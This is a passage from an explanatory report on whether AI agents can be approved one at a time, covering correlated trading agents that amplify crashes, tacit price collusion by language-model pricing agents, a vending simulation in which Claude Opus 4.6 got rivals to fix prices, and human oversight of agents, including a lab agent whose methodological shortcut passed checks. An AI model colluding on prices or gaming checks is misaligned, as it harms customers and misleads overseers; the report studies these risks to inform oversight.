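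The wholesaler could build the simulation from its own past sales and its suppliers' actual delivery times. It should look at the worst months before the average, and use them to decide how low to set the spending cap. It would still need a real trial in which staff try to cheat the agent, because a simulation contains only the tricks its designers thought of, and they would probably not have thought of a false vote for chief executive.

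Passing all these tests would be decent evidence that the agent can order tinned tomatoes within a cap, but much weaker evidence about the supply chain as a whole. In the Beer Game, the factory received the most erratic orders, although its agent used the same model as the retailer's. A real factory could test its own agent thoroughly and still have no way to test the agents of the companies that order from it.

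## Whether approving each system separately is enough: markets

Companies usually test a trading agent by replaying past prices and calculating how much money the agent would have made. In such a test, the agent can sell everything it owns without moving the price. This is a fair simplification for one small account. But if thousands of accounts sell the same share within a few minutes, their orders determine the price, and a test of one agent cannot show what happens.

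Savings accounts have a similar problem. Suppose 50,000 customers of a bank, with $20,000 each, tell their agents to move the money whenever a rival pays half a percentage point more. Each agent would pass any test of whether it follows instructions. But if a rival raises its rate by that much, the bank could lose $1 billion of deposits within hours. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that even legitimate agents could speed up bank runs, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

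The danger this adds depends on how similar the agents are. If half of them buy and half sell, all for bad reasons, the price hardly moves.

### Errors that do not cancel

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each agent's order into two parts. One part responds to the gap between a share's price and its true value, and pushes the price towards that value. The other part is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion. Let σ² be the variance of this second part for a single agent, and ρ the average correlation between two agents. If ρ is 0, the agents' deviations are unrelated, and if it is 1, they always move together. The variance of the average deviation of *N* agents is then

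(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The formula comes from adding the agents' *N* variances, each σ², to their *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each ρσ², and dividing the total by *N*². As more agents join, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second stays the same.

Ross and colleagues estimate that σ² is 0.021 and that the second term, which they call a floor, is 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.48. Increasing the number of agents from ten to a thousand reduces the variance only from about 0.011 to 0.010. If the agents were independent, it would fall from 0.0021 to 0.00002. A thousand of these agents therefore cancel out each other's deviations about as well as two independent agents would.

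The estimates come from seven models that each responded to 64 invented market situations. Ross and colleagues varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views, and averaged five answers from each model in each situation. When they compared the models in pairs, the pairs with higher scores on general ability tests gave more strongly correlated answers. Pairs from the same company were not detectably more or less correlated than pairs from different companies, so a market in which firms buy from rival suppliers may be less varied than it looks.

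The finding about suppliers is weaker than the one about correlation, because probably only three of the 21 pairs among the seven models shared a supplier. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the trend with ability is less certain than it would be with 21 independent observations. Some of the shared behaviour may be sensible, as when ten agents sell a company's shares because an analyst has correctly warned that it is in trouble.

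Other research suggests that models tend to make similar errors. Ross and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models, which agreed on roughly 60% of incorrect answers. In another study, ten forecasting models in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, which would imply a correlation of nearly 0.7 by the formula above.

### Accurate and misleading information

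Agents that act alike can be useful if they are right. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market for one stock. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through and dropped to $90 two-thirds of the way through. Some traders bought and sold at random. The rest were copies of one language model, which received a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value.

The price followed the true value more closely as the researchers replaced more of the random traders with models. With models alone, the average gap between price and true value was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests, but it traded the most cautiously, so it corrected wrong prices more slowly.

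The researchers then gave every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. The average gap between price and value rose to five to seven times what random traders alone produced. When the true value jumped, the agents should have bought, but many decided that the share was overpriced and sold. The proportion of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% for all three models with mixed, harmless commentary to 42% for Sonnet, 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini.

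Few real markets are this extreme. The comments contained directions to trade on the lower value, which makes them closer to instructions than to news, and every agent in a run used the same model and read the same comments. The researchers ran each condition only three times. They also varied the models' share of the market but not the total number of agents, so they did not test the formula's prediction that the floor stays the same as the number of agents grows. The good result depends on an equally generous assumption, that agents receive a reliable estimate of what a share is worth, which real investors do not.

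### One false headline

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, looked for safeguards in 15 academic designs for trading agents. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. None required the agent both to record where a report came from and to find a second source before acting on it. Seven designs had published code, but none of it enforced a loss limit or position limit outside the model. The code released for QuantAgent lacked the risk agent and loss limit that its paper describes.

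These are research prototypes, and none of the published code can place an order by itself, so they are weak evidence about commercial products. But anyone can connect one to a brokerage account. The most widely used design, TradingAgents, took more than four minutes to make a decision even in its fastest configuration, so its owner couldn't rely on it to react to a sudden fall in prices.

Wang and Saxena next asked three models what to do with 300 shares in a company after an unsourced report that it was under investigation for its accounting. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

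The models also saw four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold all their shares after reading a copy of the false press release that cost the American company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000. But Luna nearly always kept its shares after reading a false 2013 news report of an attack on the US president or a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation.

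Gemini, by contrast, appeared careful because it often recognized the hoax. It sold in only 28% of cases when the 2013 report named Barack Obama, and most of its other answers identified the report as an old hoax. When "the President" replaced his name, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. A company that tested its agent only on famous hoaxes could therefore conclude that the agent was cautious when it had only recognized the examples.

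Wang and Saxena simulated a market for one stock worth $100 a share to find out how such decisions would affect its price. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, selling or buying as often as the real models had. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. One agent's sale moved the price by only about 12 cents.

The false headline caused a crash (a fall of at least 5%) in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200 and every run with 300 or more. With 400 agents, the price fell by nearly 10% on average, then recovered within minutes. The agents' owners lost about 5% of their holdings because many of the sales were made near the bottom. Together, the 400 agents held 120,000 shares. An ordinary seller who sold the same number over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%, because other traders had more time to buy.

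Some agents also made a crash worse without any false news. In a crash like that of May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9% and mostly recovered within the hour, 400 DeepSeek agents increased the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. They tended to sell when a price dropped and their shares were already worth less than they had paid. Luna agents didn't trade on price changes alone and had no effect.

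### Controls that worked, and one that backfired

Wang and Saxena then added the missing safeguards. The fast halt froze the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. The hard limits capped each agent's shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. Confirmation let an agent act on a headline only if a second source supported it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

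| Safeguard | False headline | Ordinary large sale | Crash like 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Confirmation only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Used alone, the fast halt helped more than any other safeguard. It doesn't depend on what the model reads or on whether the agents differ, because a broker can apply it using only prices and positions. It also didn't leave investors stuck holding a share whose true value had fallen. When the true value dropped by 8%, agents without safeguards pushed the price about 10% below the new value. With the halt and the hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

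The halt sometimes stopped trading unnecessarily. In an hour with no shock, it stopped trading an average of 0.6 times among 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times among 400 Gemini agents, which trade more.

American exchanges already pause trading in a share if its price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes. In 300 simulated runs with the false headline, trading never paused. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. In the simulated crash like the one in 2010, trading paused twice per run, but DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall to 12.9%.

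A *stop-loss*, which many investors consider prudent, is an order to sell automatically once a loss reaches a set level. When every simulated agent sold at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales pushed other agents past their own 3% limit, and those agents' sales pushed still more past theirs. A limit that stopped an agent from trading helped in the same market. A broker that tested one account at a time would probably approve the stop-loss, and might even prefer it, because it limits the loss on a single account.

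### How far the simulation resembles a real market

The simulated market was about as deep as the market for a thinly traded share. The 400 agents' holdings were worth $12 million, an amount that typically changes hands within a minute in the shares of the largest American companies. Wang and Saxena found that it took proportionally more agents to crash deeper markets. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. The researchers compare that number with about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts.

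That comparison makes a crash look easier to cause than it is. Each simulated agent held $30,000, while the average Robinhood agent account has held less than $2,000. The 1,500 agents would own $45 million of one company's shares, which is 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts in late October, and customers are unlikely to put that much into a single company. A crash is more plausible in the shares of a small company that becomes popular online, because far less money could move its price.

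The agents were also simpler than some real ones. They answered a single question and could not search for a second source, which a good commercial agent might do. Most of them also did not split their sales into smaller orders. When each agent split its sale into four equal orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, but 400 still did.

Variety helped in a similar way, mainly by raising the number of agents needed to crash the market. With instructions written for five kinds of investor, from a day trader to a retiree, 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in only 4% of runs, but 400 crashed it every time. Giving each agent its own timetable, with decisions one to ten minutes apart, reduced the crash rate for 400 agents from 100% to 13%, but 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Mixing the three models barely helped, which fits the finding by Ross and colleagues that different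 suppliers don't guarantee different behaviour.

The simulation is therefore poor evidence of how likely a crash is this year, but much better evidence that individually harmless trades can together cause a crash, and that a brokerage can choose a safeguard that looks sensible for each customer but harms all of them.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Agents can also harm customers by competing too cautiously. Two kiosks buy water at $1 a bottle and share 100 customers a day. If both charge $1.20, each earns $10 a day. If both charge $2 and nobody walks away, each earns $50. One kiosk could take every customer and earn $90 by charging $1.90, but only until the other cuts its price too. An agent that expects this may leave the price at $2, and its owner will see high profits.

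*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports experiments in which agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over many rounds. The agents received past prices but could not communicate with each other, and nobody instructed them to collude. Their prices still settled above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. When the instructions reminded agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The agents' written plans suggested that they set prices to avoid a price war.

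American law generally forbids competitors to agree on prices but allows them to match each other's prices without an agreement. A regulator who read these agents' messages would find no agreement, and a test of either agent alone would show only that it was good at making money.

Later experiments found similar results in other settings, but also conditions in which high prices break down. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo and colleagues report that identical agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when some agents cared less about future profits than others, and to 7% when they had different data. Adding competitors also reduced the increase. Combining a larger language model with a smaller one did not, because one tended to lead and the other to follow. High prices are therefore more likely when two shops use the same pricing service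 than when twenty shops use different ones.

Agents that can talk to each other can also agree on prices explicitly. In early 2026, in Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' vending simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 got its rivals to join it in charging $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. This kind of price-fixing is easier to catch because investigators can read the agents' emails, provided somebody keeps them.

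Something similar could happen among the dealers who offer to buy and sell shares all day and earn the gap between the two prices. Human dealers have done it without computers. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap at 25 cents or more. No single quote looked suspicious until they compared many dealers over time. Research by Dou, Goldstein and Ji suggests that trading programs can learn to restrain competition without communicating, though these programs learn by trial and error and are not language models.

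### Live trading contests

Contests with real money avoid some of the simplifications of simulated markets. The best known is Alpha Arena, in which the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives from 18 October to 3 November 2025. All six received the same kind of market data and the same instructions.

| Model | Return after 17 days |
|---|---|
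| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

The models lost 28% on average. The wide spread in their results is compatible with the claim that models act alike, because a correlation of about 0.5 still allows considerable differences, and the models traded with borrowed money, which magnifies small ones.

The ranking is very weak evidence of skill. Even if an investment strategy truly beat the market by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 20 points, it would take about 16 years for the average lead to reach twice its standard error. One 17-day run per model cannot distinguish skill from luck. Newer models have also replaced all six.

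A contest provides even less evidence about the danger of many agents trading together. Six accounts with $60,000 between them can't move the price of bitcoin, so no contestant's trades affected the market. A more useful contest would publish each model's orders minute by minute and measure how often the models sold at the same moment. It would also repeat each model's run many times with separate accounts.

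### The case for letting more agents trade

Optimists expect agents to improve *liquidity*, the ease with which investors can buy or sell without moving the price. An agent can read a small company's accounts within minutes of publication, even if no human analyst follows it. If many agents do so, prices should reflect news sooner, and investors should find buyers more easily when trading is light. Staff at the International Monetary Fund made a version of this argument in 2024, in *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile*.

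Some evidence that automated trading can benefit markets predates language models. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's gradual introduction of automatic price quotes in 2003, which made trading by computer easier in some shares before others. It found that algorithmic trading reduced trading costs, especially for large companies' shares. The simulation by Ross and colleagues offers some evidence about language models, because adding more of them made prices more accurate when their information was sound.

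In dollar terms alone, these gains could outweigh the harm from occasional crashes. If agents cut trading costs by 0.01% on $10 billion of trades a day, investors would save $250 million over 250 trading days. A brief crash once a year, in which agents sold $1 billion of shares at 6% below their value, would cost the sellers $60 million, and the buyers would gain most of that.

But the totals assume that the price recovers within the hour. If investors have borrowed to buy shares, a sudden fall can lead their lenders to demand repayment, which forces them to sell more, and the losses can then spread to banks. Better liquidity on ordinary days also doesn't guarantee liquidity in a crisis, because the agents that usually buy may all stop buying at once. The strongest argument for optimism is that fast trading halts prevented the simulated crashes even though the agents remained in the market,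 so a market might keep most of the benefit.

### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England has become much more worried about this within a year. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, had warned in an earlier speech that trading agents might collude undetected or make markets more volatile (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). But in October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In January 2026 a parliamentary committee accused the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority of a "wait-and-see approach" (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). In April the Bank rejected the description and said it was already simulating how agents might sell together.

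In her 30 June speech *Agents of change*, deputy governor Breeden (2026) makes the fullest case for looking beyond individual firms. She argues that agents responding in similar ways to the same event could amplify a fall in prices. Regulators should therefore ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly. She doubts that a person can realistically approve every action, and wants regulators to keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are enough.

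Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) describes Breeden's speech as the Bank's first signal that AI needs rules of its own, but Breeden said only that more sophisticated governance "may be needed". The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) finds that trading firms mostly use agents for research, writing code, surveillance and other lower-risk work, so there is still time to develop that governance. If agents start to outperform older models in tests, firms may rely on them directly for trading, which would increase the risk of correlated behaviour.

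In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Only 105 firms answered in full, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), so 2% is about two firms. The figures also count firms rather than trades, and one large firm with an autonomous agent could matter more than fifty small ones.

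### Testing the whole market

Breeden wants to build on stress tests that run in several rounds. Suppose a regulator tells twenty funds that share prices have fallen by 5% and asks what their agents would do. Each agent would sell $50 million of shares, and each fund correctly reports that the market could absorb its sale. The regulator adds up the orders and estimates that selling $1 billion of shares would lower prices by another 3%. It then gives the funds the new price and asks again. If the agents sell more each time, the regulator has found a danger that no fund could have found alone.

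Agents are in some ways easier to test like this than human traders, who can take part in only a few rounds a day and may behave differently because the money isn't real. A regulator could run an agent through thousands of rounds overnight. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on such simulations, called Project Logos, to find out which features of an agent lead to herding. The results will be reliable only to the extent that the copies tested behave like the agents used in real markets.

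Ross and colleagues propose measuring the correlation between agents directly, which would be cheaper. A regulator could send the same few hundred market situations to the agents at every large broker and calculate ρ from their answers. Repeating this each year would show whether the agents were becoming more alike, though it would not predict a crash.

Breeden also raises the possibility of writing public policy objectives into agents' goals. This looks like the least promising of her ideas. An agent designed to avoid contributing to a crash would need to know what thousands of other agents were about to do, and its owner would lose money if it waited while the rest sold.

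### Halting the whole market

Breeden also suggests exploring a market-wide halt, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, for when faulty models cause a meltdown. American exchanges already pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, do so again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. These halts would do nothing about a crash in a single small company's shares, and they stop everyone from trading, including people who would have bought.

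A badly designed trading halt can also cause the selling it is meant to prevent. At the start of 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading across the market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time within half an hour of opening. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before a halt could trap them, and the authorities suspended the rule the next day. Agents that know the trigger could also rush to sell before a halt, and do so faster than those investors did.

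Halting only the agents would avoid some of this, and the simulated fast halt worked that way. Each broker could install its own halt, just as it must already have credit and capital limits, which Knight Capital failed to connect to its orders. But if halts were voluntary and the brokers serving half of the 400 simulated agents had none, those 200 agents would crash the market on their own in 92% of runs. Customers also can't fully protect themselves by choosing a careful broker, since they own the same shares as everyone else. This is a good reason to make the halt compulsory, even for a broker whose agents have passed every test.

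Regulators could then leave the halt to software at each broker, but they would still need to know whether that software covered enough of the market. If a customer runs an agent on her own computer and connects it as if she were typing the orders herself, the broker may not know that an agent is trading, let alone the regulator. The Bank of England asks whether regulators can see enough to monitor collective behaviour at all. Regulators could start by requiring brokers to label orders from agents and to report each month how much money each underlying model controls.

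## Whether human reviewers catch the errors: public administration

Software can halt trading when a price falls too fast, but a wrongly refused benefits claim produces no such signal. The letter reads well, the file looks complete, and the official who approves the refusal is often the only person who could notice the mistake before it takes effect. The Transportation Department and DOGE both counted on staff to catch a model's mistakes, and European and American rules require human review of many automated decisions. These arrangements all depend on the assumption that a person who approves a model's output will usually notice when it is wrong.

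### Automation bias

Researchers have studied for decades whether people catch a machine's errors, in cockpits and hospitals as well as offices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias leads people to act on a machine's wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An official makes the first mistake if she refuses a claim because the model misread a payslip, and the second if she never looks for a tenant's letter that the model's summary left out. The second is harder to avoid because the summary she sees contains no false statement that she could notice.

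A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributes missed errors to how people divide limited attention, so carelessness is only part of the explanation. An official with sixty files to clear will spend less attention on checking a tool that is usually right. Language models may make this worse because the fluent reasons they give make their answers more credible.

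A Polish experiment shows how misleading this fluency can be. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), several models took the qualifying exam for the board that hears public-procurement appeals, and a committee of experts marked their rulings. The committee found "cardinal errors", including a legal problem that GPT-4.1 had invented. One comment was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Marking an exam gave these experts a reason to read carefully, and they worried that less experienced lawyers would accept the same text. Another model's automatic marks differed substantially from theirs, so an agency can't safely replace a careful reader with a second model.

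Ben Green reviewed human-oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that the vast majority of research showed people to be unreliable at overseeing algorithms. He argued that requiring human oversight could do harm by giving false reassurance and making suppliers and policymakers less accountable. His review predates ChatGPT, and much of the research concerned tools such as risk scores. Reviewers might do better with language models, because they can compare a model's reasons with a claimant's documents, which is hard to do with a bare score.

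### Caseworkers with an unreliable chatbot

The most informative experiment so far suggests that human reviewers often miss the errors. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food assistance and other benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Thirty-one worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers controlled how many of the 45 suggestions were wrong, from none to 21.

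On average, caseworkers got 49% of the questions right without suggestions, 70% with them, and 76% with suggestions from the most accurate chatbots. But averages can mislead here, as in stock control, and AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* gives the same warning about people working with AI. The table gives the share of correct answers on 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion.

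| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

The results for easy questions are the most worrying. Three-quarters of caseworkers answered these correctly unaided, but fewer than a third did after seeing a wrong suggestion, so the suggestion must have led many of them away from an answer they would otherwise have got right. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so these percentages are rough. The share of correct answers also understates how often caseworkers noticed a bad suggestion, because those who rejected it but chose another wrong answer still count as wrong.

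The table can also be used to estimate how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps. If its suggestions are right with probability *a*, caseworkers will answer 85.4*a* + 29.7(1 − *a*)% of easy questions correctly. This exceeds 75% only if *a* is above about 81%. For hard questions, the threshold is about 17%. A chatbot that was right 60% of the time on both kinds would therefore make caseworkers much better at hard questions and worse at easy ones. A real chatbot built for Los Angeles caseworkers got 85% of the study's questions right, but only 76% of a smaller set when it had to write its own answers.

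Caseworkers couldn't tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its accuracy and their estimate of it was only 0.04. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot didn't depend noticeably on its quality. More experienced caseworkers did only slightly better. The median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without, so caseworkers don't appear to have spent extra time checking them.

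Officials who decide claims might do better than these caseworkers, who advise applicants on a dozen or more programmes and can't be experts in all of them. Only 4% of the caseworkers said they were very familiar with the material. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up. An official can open the rulebook and the claimant's file, which should help if she has time to read them.

### People who reject good advice

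*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found weaker automation bias. In its experiment, 1,592 members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 9.0% is 143 out of the whole public sample, so if only some of them received wrong advice, the rate among those who did was higher. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that reviewers approve everything.

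The Los Angeles caseworkers also rejected good advice. With a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of hard questions correctly, though copying its answers would have given them a perfect score. A reviewer can therefore trust advice too much in one case and too little in another. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would probably lead them to accept less bad advice but reject more good advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites research in which explanations that contrasted possible answers had this effect.

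Sending reviewers only the cases where the model is unsure saves them time, but *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests that they may still miss its errors. The study covered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% on the 46 questions that the model had right. On the 76 it had wrong, the gain was small enough to be due to chance, and people who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. A council that sends uncertain claims to officials should probably withhold the model's answer until the officials have formed their own judgment.

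### Reliance that grows with use

An official may review the same agent's work for years, whereas an experiment may last only an hour. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), he describes later results from his research, in which formats designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. People who had come to rely on the system were then less able to detect even its obvious errors. He doesn't give the size of the effect there, but its direction suggests that an agency that tests its reviewers only in their first week could overestimate how well they will catch errors later.

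A more accurate system may also make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the weaker one, who spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to accept a recommendation automatically. This did not happen in Los Angeles, where better chatbots led to better answers. The recruiters' results are a reason to test reviewers again after an upgrade, but it would be a mistake to choose a worse model because of them.

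### A trial in Colorado's unemployment office

Trials with officials who decide benefits claims are rare. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports one with eight adjudicators in Colorado's unemployment insurance programme. The adjudicators drafted follow-up questions to claimants and employers for a sample of 200 old claims, using a language model in some weeks and not in others. Six quality reviewers and managers then compared drafts without knowing which ones had been written with the model.

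All eight adjudicators found the tool useful. But it saved them an average of only four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers did not clearly prefer the drafts written with its help. Two adjudicators, however, said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed, and their drafts improved enough to match their colleagues' work.

The agency could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the tool was a clear improvement if it had run a cheaper test that compared the model's unedited drafts only with the questions officials had originally sent. Reviewers preferred the drafts in 54% of these comparisons and the original questions in 31%. But they also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators may have been unusually good, or they may have worked more carefully because they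 had no backlog and knew that somebody would judge the results.

Nobody planted errors in the model's drafts, so the trial doesn't show how many the adjudicators would have caught. If people do better work when they know they are in a trial, an announced test of reviewers will probably overstate how many errors they catch in routine work. The trial's model was also small, because the agency needed one that could run on computers it controlled.

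### Checking how an agent reached its answer

An adjudicator can read a list of draft questions in a minute, but an agent may search several databases, calculate an income and update a record before anyone looks at the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) examines what overseeing agents' work requires, using fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents.

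In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the scientists initially thought the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they examined the agent's steps. Passi and Singh quote a description of the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

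A benefits agent could make the same kind of mistake. It might take a tenant's income from the wrong month but still correctly grant her claim, because she earned little in both months. An official who checked only the outcome would approve the decision, and the same fault might later cause a seasonal worker to lose his housing support.

Passi and Singh describe three ways to oversee an agent, each with its own difficulty. One is auditing, which means reconstructing the agent's actions afterwards and can take a long time. In a study they cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to work out which two American presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour. Another is asking the agent to explain itself, which is quicker, but the explanation may be wrong.

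*Monitoring* means watching the agent while it works. The laboratory's lead researcher checked that the analysis made sense using a simple graph of a fly's left and right legs, which should move in opposite directions as it walks, rather than trying to follow everything the agent did. A council could similarly display a tenant's payslips next to the monthly income the agent had calculated. Such checks are quick but can miss errors. For example, the graph would still have looked plausible if the agent had shifted its labels by one video frame.

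*Steering* means setting the agent's instructions and limits before it starts. This can prevent a mistake altogether, but only one that somebody has foreseen.

The laboratory's scientists had advantages over benefits officials, since they were experts, were looking for mistakes in tasks with known answers, and had no claimants waiting. Even they were fooled at first, so busy officials probably would be too. But a housing claim may involve only a few documents and be much easier to check than hours of video data. The fieldwork is therefore good evidence of how an agent's mistakes can escape notice, but it gives little indication of how often they do in public offices.

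The most serious failures may be the hardest to spot. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways that agents fail, and the failures they considered most severe were also those they thought hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a particular failure thought it easier to notice than users who had not. The study didn't measure whether anybody actually noticed a failure, but these opinions suggest that training for reviewers should include real examples of agents going wrong.

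### Offices organised around one-off approvals

Even a good reviewer needs an organisation that continues oversight after an agent is launched. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, reviewed research on public administration and interviewed six officials from six German agencies. The officials described separate units, for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity, that could veto a project. Specific events, such as a new project or feature, triggered their involvement, and oversight generally didn't continue after they gave approval.

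This arrangement is better suited to a program that stays the same than to an agent whose model and surroundings keep changing. It also created conflict. Some officials said staff reduced the scope of their projects before showing them to the compliance units. Officials who had worked in teams that combined the different specialists reported better results.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using agents must do more of the daily oversight, with some central coordination. This makes sense, because a housing officer is more likely than a data protection officer to notice a strange refusal. But the six interviewees said that staff outside the digital units had heavy workloads and little technical training, and saw overseeing imperfect tools as a burden. The interviewees all came from an AI course that Schmitz coordinated, so they may be more interested in the subject than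 most officials. Few of their agencies had procedures specific to AI, so they described how their agencies oversee digital projects in general.

### What reviewers need

Reviewers need time to look beyond the model's summary. Suppose a council handles 200 housing claims a week, and reading a claimant's own documents takes 12 minutes. Reviewing every claim would take 40 hours a week, or one full-time official. If the model proposes refusing 50 of the claims, reviewing only those would take ten hours. If a manager allows one minute per claim, the official may still sign off all 200 but won't have read the documents.

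The Polish committee's results suggest that expertise helps, although years of experience made little difference in Los Angeles. Knowing the particular rule and how this model tends to misapply it may matter more than seniority. For example, a housing officer who has seen the agent confuse gross and net pay knows to check for that error.

Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, a June 2026 opinion piece in FedScoop, argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system as well as reject a single result. Formal authority can have little effect if using it takes extra work, as it did for HUD reviewers who wanted to keep a rule that DOGE's tool had flagged.

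Finally, reviewers need evidence that doesn't come from the model. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely on AI less when they must decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations also reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. An official could therefore read the tenant's letters and record a provisional decision before opening the agent's. This loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save, so a council might do it for every proposed refusal but only for a random tenth of proposed approvals.

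### Measuring review with planted errors

Agencies can measure how well their reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among the real cases, as Reid and colleagues suggest. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes the same kind of test for anyone who uses AI assistance. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. If an official in a benefits office approved a planted refusal, software would have to withdraw it before it reached a claimant.

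Suppose a council plants 50 errors over a year and its reviewer finds 30. Her estimated catch rate is 60%. With so few errors, a 95% confidence interval is roughly

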